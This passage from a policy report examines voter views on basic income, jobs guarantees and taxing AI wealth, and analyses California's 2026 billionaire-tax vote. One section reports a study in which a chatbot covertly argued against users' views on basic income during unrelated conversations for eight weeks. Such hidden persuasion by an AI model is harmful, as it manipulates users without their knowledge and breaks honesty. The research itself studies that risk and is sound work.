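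A sponsor may choose wording that helps its cause, and Data for Progress wanted to show that voters would tax AI companies. But sponsorship cannot easily explain why polls by Blue Rose and CSAIP found that the public prefers jobs to cash, since both groups also favour redistribution and had no reason to want that result.

The magazine The Argument found in its own polling that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a UBI if AI caused the widespread harm that many fear. One of its journalists noted that the answers depend on whether people have $15,000 or $50,000 a year in mind.

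### How easily people change their minds

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change what people think about basic income. They chose the subject partly because few Americans have firm views on it and partly because AI companies have an interest in it. For example, Altman helped fund a large trial of cash payments.

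The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota who had used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on UBI whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. For example, if someone who favoured UBI asked about household budgets, it could raise a doubt about the policy. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

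| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because it rarely happened. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had come across UBI in a conversation. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics, but 40% still never encountered it. Passing remarks also seem to persuade weakly. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings to mention UBI heard more of these remarks but changed their minds no more than others did.

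The 21-point change from an open conversation is about as large as the gaps between many American polls, which suggests that people hold these opinions loosely. The conversations also moved supporters of UBI by 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), compared with 0.22 for opponents. That fits the result in Switzerland, where support was lower after a campaign than in a survey. But the researchers measured the effect straight after the conversation, and some of it would probably have faded. In their similar study of opinions about social media, about 60% of the change remained after three weeks.

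### What self-interest would predict

In a 1981 paper, Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard gave economists their standard account of who wants redistribution. In their model, everyone pays the same tax rate and gets the same payment back, so voters are in effect choosing the size of a basic income. People with below-average incomes receive more than they pay. Very high incomes pull up the average, so most voters are below it and should want at least some redistribution. They do not want a 100% tax, because people would then have no reason to work.

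In a common simplified version of the model, a person's income after tax and the payment is:

(1 − *t*) × own income + (*t* − *t*²/2) × average income

Here *t* is the tax rate, and *t*²/2 stands for the income lost because taxes discourage work. The best rate for a voter is 1 − (the voter's income ÷ average income). The example below takes a voter in the middle of the income scale, first in the present economy and then after automation has raised average income by a quarter, with all the gain going to people at the top.

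| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average income | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Middle voter's income | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Tax rate this voter prefers | 37.5% | 50% |
| Tax paid | $18,750 | $25,000 |
| Payment received | $24,375 | $37,500 |
| Net gain | $5,625 | $12,500 |

The model predicts that automation that enriches only the top would make most voters want a larger basic income. It correctly predicts that people on low incomes are more favourable, as the European Social Survey found. It predicts the overall level of support poorly, because most Swiss voters earned less than the average and most of them voted no. Some may have doubted that the money would arrive, or expected to earn more later. The model also assumes that people consider only what they would gain, and leaves out what they think is fair.

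### Whether fear of automation raises support

Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses from AI, the most common fear in every state. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a poll of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. If people are self-interested in the way Meltzer and Richard assumed, those who fear job losses should want more redistribution as insurance.

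In a 2019 paper on 17 European countries, Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found that people in routine jobs, which machines can most easily take over, were more likely to want the government to reduce income differences. The link was stronger for well-paid workers, who have more income to lose. But the correlation may reflect other differences between people who do routine work and people who do not. It also concerns redistribution in general rather than basic income. In the 2016 European data, Clau Dermont and David Weisstanner found that workers at high risk of automation were no more likely than others to support basic income.

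Experiments can separate the effect of fearing automation from the effects of a person's other traits. *No Rage Against the Machines* reports three that Baobao Zhang ran with American workers. Zhang told randomly chosen participants how automation was already affecting jobs and what experts expected next. The information convinced them that machines threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

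Workers who worry about technology may want something other than compensation. Aina Gallego and colleagues (2022) surveyed workers in Spain and found little evidence, in either correlations or an experiment, that the worried ones wanted more generous support. Those workers were more likely to want the government to slow technological change. Researchers at Caltech found a similar pattern in the United States and Canada, where people who see AI as a replacement for human labour were more likely to favour automation taxes, strict regulation of AI and limits on immigration. The Luddites also mostly wanted regulation rather than relief.

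*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a 2024 survey that described several possible effects of workplace AI to people in 11 countries. Support for strict rules was strongest when AI destroyed jobs without making firms more profitable, and much weaker when it also created new jobs. This held for voters on the left and the right, including supporters of the radical right. People apparently judge AI by its effect on employment, which fits the American preference for jobs over cash.

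Zhang's result does not show what would happen if AI put millions out of work. Reading about a threat is very different from losing a wage, and even those who believed the information may have expected other people's jobs to go first. The open conversations about UBI had a large effect because the chatbot argued for or against the policy itself. People who are only given information about automation have to work out for themselves that a basic income might be the answer, and many seem to reach a different conclusion.

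### Who deserves help

Research on deservingness offers one reason why. Van Oorschot, who also worked on the European data on basic income, proposed in 2000 that people use five criteria to judge who should get public help. The table applies them to a worker who has lost a job to AI and to UBI recipients.

| Criterion | Worker replaced by AI | Recipients of a UBI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control: is the person to blame? | No | Some may be |
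| Attitude: is the person grateful and willing to cooperate? | Usually willing to look for work | The scheme does not ask |
| Reciprocity: has the person contributed? | Yes, by working and paying taxes | Some have not |
| Identity: is the person one of us? | Usually | Depends on who qualifies |
| Need: does the person lack money? | Often | Includes millionaires |

A worker replaced by a machine does well on every criterion for deserving help. A UBI does badly because it is paid regardless of these criteria, which is its main attraction for supporters. Automation can therefore increase sympathy for displaced workers without increasing support for a payment that also goes to everybody else.

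Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen showed how quickly people apply such judgements in a 2014 study of Danes and Americans. Danes were more generous when asked about a welfare recipient without being given any details. But Danes' and Americans' answers almost matched each other's when the recipient was described as a man who had always worked until an injury and wanted to work again, or as a healthy man who had never had a job and did not want one. Much of the difference between the countries may therefore lie in whom people imagine when they hear about welfare.

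Americans show the same mixture of generosity and suspicion toward the poor. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% said the government spends too little on people in need, and 76% thought the federal government had at least a moderate amount of responsibility for tackling poverty. But 62% considered personal choices a major reason people stay poor, and 55% wanted adults on Medicaid to prove that they were working or looking for work. More people wanted to spend more on the poor than wanted to give everyone money, because aid to the poor lets them set conditions that a universal payment does not.

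People also trust themselves to keep working more than they trust others to. In a Demoscope poll before the Swiss vote, only 2% of people said they would stop working if they had a basic income, while about a third thought others would.

### What people would lose with their jobs

Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a Blue Rose poll of 12,000 Americans about a future in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Fewer than 30%, even among the young, thought it would be good to be free to follow their interests. Most thought that jobs give people dignity and purpose. Respondents preferred that the government support people in such a world through a jobs guarantee rather than a basic income. Consistent Democratic voters leaned towards a basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and nonvoters preferred guaranteed jobs.

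One difficulty with these answers is that a government that promised everyone a job would have to find tasks that machines could not do more cheaply. Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, suggests work that is useful to society. Caring for old people and keeping them company might qualify, since many would want a human to do it. But if people knew that a machine could do their job better, the job might not give them the dignity they wanted from it.

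Basic income met the same objection in Britain. Prospect's *Universal basic income* reported on focus groups with people who were just about managing financially. They distrusted the idea because it broke the link between effort and reward, and they did not change their minds when the interviewer explained the threat from robots. Three times as many people preferred a "Universal Working Income", which would protect part of their earnings from tax. This alternative was the article's own proposal, so there was reason to present it well.

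Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, tried to measure the value of work apart from pay. Jacobs, who works at Oxford University and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. His model gives the yearly payment that would persuade someone to leave a job:

Payment needed = salary + (value of the job apart from pay − value of life without it)

A teacher might earn $50,000 a year, value the job's purpose and companionship at another $15,000, and value the free time gained by leaving at $10,000. The teacher would then need $55,000 a year to leave. If the free time were worth $20,000, $45,000 would be enough.

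To find these amounts, Jacobs offered workers a guaranteed income if they quit, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%.

| Income offered, as a share of salary | Workers who would quit |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | Just over half |
| 90% | About 65% |
| 100% | About 75% |
| 120% | 80% |

Most workers would accept a lower income to stop working, although 81% said they were satisfied with their jobs. The fifth who refused every offer were almost equally common among people with low, middle and high incomes, so attachment to work is not limited to the well paid. A third of the workers valued their job mainly for its purpose and a quarter mainly for its pay. Of those who worked mainly for pay, 79% would spend their time on leisure or travel, while most of those who worked for purpose would volunteer or care for others.

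Many people would leave their jobs for money, yet prefer a jobs guarantee to a basic income. They may think that work is good for people in general but that they themselves could manage without it. The amounts also matter, since few of the proposed basic incomes would replace a full salary. Jacobs's offer also differed from a UBI, which people would keep if they went on working. In the trial that Altman helped fund, people who received $1,000 a month worked only slightly less.

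Jacobs suggests that attachment to work helps explain why automation has often pushed voters towards the populist right, even in countries with good benefits. Cash payments can replace a wage but not the status or companionship of a job. In his survey, people who worked mainly for pay supported redistribution most. Among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, those who valued work for other reasons became more pessimistic about politics. These are correlations from an online survey, and the Indian respondents were mostly graduates in office jobs. But they are consistent with the experiments in which fear of automation did not increase demand for cash payments.

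### How the public's views compare with the leaders'

Musk promises cheques without saying who would pay for them. The public likes taxes on AI companies but is doubtful about cheques. In Blue Rose's March poll, 55% said that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should bear financial responsibility for the jobs it eliminates, while 24% thought they should keep whatever profit the market allows.

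Marc Andreessen and David Sacks are closer to the public on the value of work. Many voters would agree with Andreessen that people want to be useful, and with Sacks that a life on welfare is nothing to look forward to. But both men also want light regulation of AI, and few voters share their confidence in markets. Fathom's *AI Governance* found that Americans preferred preserving the meaning and security of work to letting market forces decide, by 66% to 23%. The founders in the 2017 survey also differed from the public in their confidence in markets. Most of them wanted to tax the rich but also to make firing easier.

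Altman's move from cash towards public ownership has brought him nearer to public opinion. In the Blue Rose poll on a world without paid work, the most popular answer to who should own robots and AI was an equal share for every citizen. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reported that 69% supported making AI companies transfer half of their shares to a public fund, as Sanders's bill would. OpenAI has discussed a 5% stake. Support for the larger stake might fall once people heard about the risks to investment and property rights, because ownership policies did worse than jobs policies in CSAIP's survey after people had read arguments on both sides.

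The proposals from Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, match the public's priorities best because they put help with finding and keeping work ahead of a basic income. But even a popular plan would meet distrust. In the Blue Rose survey, 36% of people believed leaders in government and technology who say that AI's productivity will benefit everyone, and 56% did not. Only 26% believed these leaders' claim that AI will not cause widespread job losses.

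In the same poll, 49% supported funding a programme to protect workers through a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, while 27% supported a tax on personal wealth above $50 million. Californians voted on a wealth tax in November 2026.

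## California's vote on a billionaire tax in 2026

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a proposed one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires, with most of the money going to health care. Many of these billionaires made their fortunes running or investing in technology companies. The campaign showed how some of them responded to a specific tax, not just what they say about redistribution in surveys and essays. Several of the richest spent heavily to defeat it. Voters rejected it and narrowly approved a rival measure, Proposition 42, that bans taxes of this kind.

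### What the measure would have done

SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, a health workers' union, sponsored the measure in response to the July 2025 federal law that cut Medicaid and food stamps. The findings in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* put the loss to Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, at up to $19 billion a year. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, expected about 1.3 million Californians to lose Medi-Cal cover by 2029–30.

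The tax would have applied to people who lived in California on 1 January 2026 and were worth more than $1 billion at the end of that year. The rate rose from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion and applied to the whole fortune. Someone with $1.04 billion would have paid 2%, or $20.8 million, and someone with $1.1 billion would have paid $55 million. The measure exempted directly owned real estate and most pensions and retirement accounts. Health care would have received 90% of the money, and education and food aid the rest.

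Galle, Gamage and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped draft the measure, make the case for the tax in *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax*. They estimate that American billionaires paid 24% of their true income in tax in 2018–2020, compared with an average of 30% for everyone, mainly because gains on unsold shares aren't taxed. The wealth of California's billionaires grew by 30% in 2025. Someone who gained 30% and then paid 5% of their wealth in tax would still have been 23.5% richer.

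### One founder's bill

The Budget & Policy Center used Mark Zuckerberg as an example, because his wealth is mostly shares in Meta. With $200 billion of taxable wealth, he would have owed $10 billion. He could have paid it all in 2027 or spread it over five years, with a yearly charge of 7.5% on the unpaid balance.

| Year | Instalment | Charge | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | $2.0 billion | none | $2.0 billion |
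| 2028 | $2.0 billion | $0.60 billion | $2.60 billion |
| 2029 | $2.0 billion | $0.45 billion | $2.45 billion |
| 2030 | $2.0 billion | $0.30 billion | $2.30 billion |
| 2031 | $2.0 billion | $0.15 billion | $2.15 billion |
| All five years | $10.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $11.5 billion |

Galle and colleagues calculate that Zuckerberg could have sold 5% of his shares and still owned 13% of Meta, down from 13.7%, but they leave out the tax on the sale. His shares cost him almost nothing, so he would have owed about 37% of the proceeds in federal and state income tax. To have $10 billion left after income tax, he would have had to sell about $16 billion of shares, which would have reduced his stake to about 12.6%. Roughly $2 billion of that income tax would have gone to California on top of the wealth tax. He could have borrowed instead of selling.

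Mark Zuckerberg seems to have worried more about keeping control of Meta than about the money. In October 2026 Meta disclosed that it would give him non-voting shares, which he could sell to pay the tax without losing control. In return, he promised to stay in California for eight years unless circumstances changed materially, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

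Founders of private companies often have no shares they can easily sell, so the measure let them postpone the tax if it exceeded the total value of their publicly traded assets. They would then have paid 5% of whatever they later took out of the company.

The rules for valuing private companies were less generous. The investor Garry Tan claimed that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, would be taxed as if they owned 30% of its parent company, Alphabet, because they each had about 30% of the votes. Galle and colleagues rightly replied that this rule did not cover publicly traded companies. They also called the rule optional for private companies, but this understates how hard it would have been to avoid. Tax officials would have presumed that a founder's share of a private company was at least as large as their share of the votes. To use an appraisal instead, the founder would have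 needed "clear and convincing evidence" that the presumed value was much too high.

For example, a founder might own 15% of a private company worth $10 billion and control half the votes. A 5% tax on the real stake of $1.5 billion would be $75 million. The tax would be $250 million if the founder were presumed to own half the company, which is a sixth of what the founder actually owned. Most founders in this position could probably have proved that their stake was smaller, but it was reasonable to fear a long dispute.

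### How much it would have raised

The union expected the tax to raise about $100 billion. The drafters started with *Forbes*'s estimate that California's 213 billionaires owned $2.18 trillion on 1 January 2026. They took 5% of that, or $109 billion, and subtracted 10% for tax avoidance.

The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst gave a less precise estimate in the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, predicting that the tax would raise "tens of billions of dollars" over several years, with a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax if some billionaires left. In December 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office had warned more strongly of a likely loss of "hundreds of millions of dollars or more per year".

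The Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford, estimated in *Prop 40* (2026) that the tax would raise about $40 billion at best and leave California at least $25 billion worse off in the long run. Newsweek described a Hoover paper with more pessimistic estimates of about $30 billion raised and a net loss of $38.9 billion.

Part of the gap between $100 billion and $40 billion comes from six billionaires, including Page and Brin, who publicly left before the January deadline. They owned roughly $536 billion, and a 5% tax on that would be about $27 billion. The rest comes from other assumptions, including those about exempt property, valuation disputes and people who may have left quietly.

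Hoover's net loss depends on how it values future income tax. It treats the lost tax as a yearly sum that grows for ever, so its value today is:

Value today = first year's loss ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the percentage by which a payment is worth less for each year it is delayed. The table shows the state's net gain or loss if the first-year loss is $1 billion, the top of the Legislative Analyst's range.

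| Discount rate minus growth rate | Lost income tax, value today | Net result if the tax raises $40 billion | Net result if it raises $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 points | $67 billion | −$27 billion | +$33 billion |
| 2.5 points | $40 billion | $0 | +$60 billion |
| 4 points | $25 billion | +$15 billion | +$75 billion |

A small change in an assumption about the distant future therefore turns a loss into a gain. The calculation also assumes that the people who leave never come back and that nobody equally rich takes their place.

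The drafters' main reply is that billionaires pay little state income tax compared with what they own. A paper that one of them co-wrote estimated that billionaires pay about $3.2 billion a year, or 2.4% of the state's income tax. The full 5% tax, before any avoidance, would have equalled about 34 years of those payments. Page and Brin sold no Alphabet shares and took no pay or dividends from the company in 2019, 2020 or 2023, so their departure would have cost the state little in those years. The drafters also note that California taxes a company's profits according to its sales in the state, wherever its owner lives.

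Hoover answers that departing founders also take future companies and jobs with them. Losing those could matter more than losing the founders' own income tax, but Hoover acknowledges that nobody has had time to estimate the effect.

Even $100 billion would have replaced only about five years of the expected Medi-Cal losses, and $40 billion about two. Hoover found that two-thirds of the federal cuts would come after 2030, when most of the money would have been gone.

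### Whether billionaires leave

The drafters set the residence date ten months before the vote so that nobody could avoid the tax by moving once the measure looked likely to pass. But the union filed the measure 77 days before that date, which gave well-advised people time to try to leave. It was never settled whether the six who announced their departure had legally left. California decides residence by where a person's home, family and business ties are, so a new house in Florida is not enough. Galle and colleagues thought most of the departures would fail this test, while Hoover treated them as real.

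Hoover itself argues that billionaires who were certain of winning their residency disputes would not have needed to spend so much on defeating the measure. If so, the billionaires who spent that money thought they might have to pay, and Hoover should not have removed all of their wealth from the tax base.

The early departures mattered less to the November vote than they seemed to, because California had already lost the income tax of those who left and would regain it only if defeat of the measure persuaded them to return. People who still lived in California in January could not escape the tax by leaving later. They might still have left for fear of a second wealth tax, and California's history gives some grounds for that fear. Voters approved a temporary surcharge on high incomes in 2012, extended it in 2016 and made it indefinite on the day they rejected Proposition 40.

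Research on ordinary income tax finds small effects on migration. The Budget & Policy Center cites Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu's study of the 2012 surcharge, which found that about 535 of nearly 67,000 top taxpayers left because of it. Wealth taxes seem to cause more people to move. In Spain and Switzerland, where rates differ between regions, each additional percentage point of wealth tax changed the number of taxpayers by about 8% to 10%.

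The Spanish and Swiss estimates are for yearly taxes, so they cannot simply be multiplied by five to conclude that 40% to 50% of billionaires would leave. A single 5% tax takes about as much of a fortune as a yearly tax of 0.2% does over 25 years. On those estimates, a yearly 0.2% tax would drive away about 2% of taxpayers. This is probably too low for billionaires, since the Center notes that the richest Spaniards responded more strongly and that the 400 richest Americans have been quite sensitive to state taxes on inheritance. A tax with a deadline also gives people a reason to leave before it.

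### Supporters and opponents

Senator Bernie Sanders and several unions campaigned for the measure, as did Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose district includes much of Silicon Valley. Sanders said the country could not thrive "when so few own so much".

The main opposition committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million, including over $100 million from Brin. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was another large donor. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reported that opponents outspent supporters by ten to one. Ceres Courier's *How the state voted on 14 propositions* (2026) put spending on all 14 state measures that year at nearly $1 billion, a record.

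The opponents' campaign argued that billionaires would leave and stop paying California income tax, which would hurt the state's budget later. The California Secretary of State's *Argument Against Proposition 40* also claimed there was "no accountability or oversight". This was an exaggeration, because the measure required yearly reports to the Legislature on how the state spent the money. But lawmakers would have had wide discretion over spending within health care, and would not have had to replace the lost federal funding.

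Many opponents of the tax would not have had to pay it. The California Medical Association and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates opposed it even though it would have funded health care. The California Teachers Association also opposed it, and had a financial reason to do so, because schools are normally guaranteed a share of state revenue and the measure exempted the money it raised from that rule.

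Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, called the tax a bad deal for California but favoured a federal minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million. In June the union offered to cut the rate to 2%, which would have raised about $39 billion by the drafters' method. Newsom's office replied that the tax was still fundamentally flawed, so the rate was not his main objection.

Among AI leaders, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, came closest to accepting the tax, telling Bloomberg Television in January 2026 that he was "perfectly fine" with it. No head of a leading AI lab appears to have campaigned for it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants higher taxes on AI wealth, criticised badly designed wealth taxes that same month. The share tax that Sam Altman proposed in 2021 would have reduced a founder's stake by about 5% in two years, but it would have applied nationwide, so nobody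 could have avoided it by moving to another state.

### The result and the rival measures

Opponents of the tax also put two constitutional amendments on the ballot. Proposition 41 would have required audits of programmes funded by new special taxes and kept the revenue from those taxes under the state's spending cap. Proposition 42 banned new state taxes on shares, businesses, retirement accounts and other personal property, and most retroactive taxes. Both conflicted with Proposition 40, the billionaire tax. If either received more "yes" votes than Proposition 40, a court could have struck down the tax even if a majority had approved it.

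| | Proposition 40 (the tax) | Proposition 42 (the ban) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count on 9 November | 47.1% yes, 52.9% no | 51.7% yes, 48.3% no |
| Later reports | 52% no | Ahead by 2.6 points with 96% counted |
| Outcome | Rejected | Approved |

ABC News reported the later figure for the tax on 20 November, and Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026) reported the one for the ban. California is due to publish certified results by 11 December. Because the tax lost, neither rival measure was needed to block it.

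Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, reported that billionaires had put $159 million into Proposition 42, and described the measure as a new obstacle to wealth taxes. It is a serious obstacle for the Legislature, which can no longer pass such a tax without going back to voters, but a smaller one for a union that can gather signatures. Proposition 40 was a constitutional amendment, and another initiative of that kind could overturn the ban with a simple majority.

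### Why the donors opposed it

Self-interest is an obvious explanation. Galle and colleagues valued Brin's Alphabet shares at about $120 billion, so his bill on those alone would have been about $6 billion. In purely financial terms, a $100 million donation was worth making if it reduced his chance of paying by at least 1.7 percentage points. This does not prove that money was his motive, because someone who thought the tax would damage California would also have had a reason to donate.

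The committee's donors paid for the campaigns against Proposition 40 and for Proposition 42, a ban on every other wealth tax in California. Their objection probably went beyond Proposition 40's design, with its retroactive date and its rules on voting shares, because people who objected only to the design had no need to ban other wealth taxes. They may still have objected only to state wealth taxes, since the ban leaves Congress free to tax wealth. Newsom also endorsed Proposition 42, which is consistent with his proposal for a federal tax. The donors would show that they share his position if they backed a federal tax like his.

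The campaign is consistent with the 2017 survey, in which technology founders supported higher taxes on income, not on shares. Amodei had warned billionaires that they would get a bad tax if they refused a good one. That did not happen in this case, as they fought a tax they considered bad and won a ban.

### What voters rejected

On the same ballot, Californians extended a tax increase on individual incomes above $371,000. The measure, Proposition 3, funds schools and health care (California Secretary of State, *Official Voter Information Guide*, 2026). Voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners. Walters's commentary *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* (2026) placed the defeat of the wealth tax in a long history of Californians resisting taxes, but the approval of Proposition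 3 does not fit that history well. The title of Hwang, Yu and Kuang's article, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026), is a fairer description of the results.

Propositions 3 and 40 differed in too many ways for their results to show whether voters accept taxes on income but reject taxes on wealth. Proposition 3 extended an existing tax, while Proposition 40 would have created the country's first tax of its kind. The governor and a $333 million campaign opposed Proposition 40. Supporters of Proposition 42 also advertised it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, so some people may have voted for it to protect their own savings.

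A University of California, Berkeley poll before the election found that 45% of registered voters supported the tax, 43% opposed it and 12% were undecided. If everyone with an opinion kept it and voted, about three-quarters of the undecided voters must have voted no. Heavy advertising could explain this, but undecided voters often reject ballot measures anyway.

The tax's backers claimed they would have won with "some minor adjustments" (Bramwell, 2026, *Billionaire Tax, Take Two?*), and they have talked of trying again in 2028. Wesley Hussey, a political scientist at California State University, Sacramento, doubts they will soon get such a favourable electorate. Since 52% voted against the tax, a switch by just over two in every hundred voters would have given it a majority. It would have needed a larger switch to survive, because Proposition 42 had about 450,000 more "yes" votes than the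 tax in the count of 9 November.
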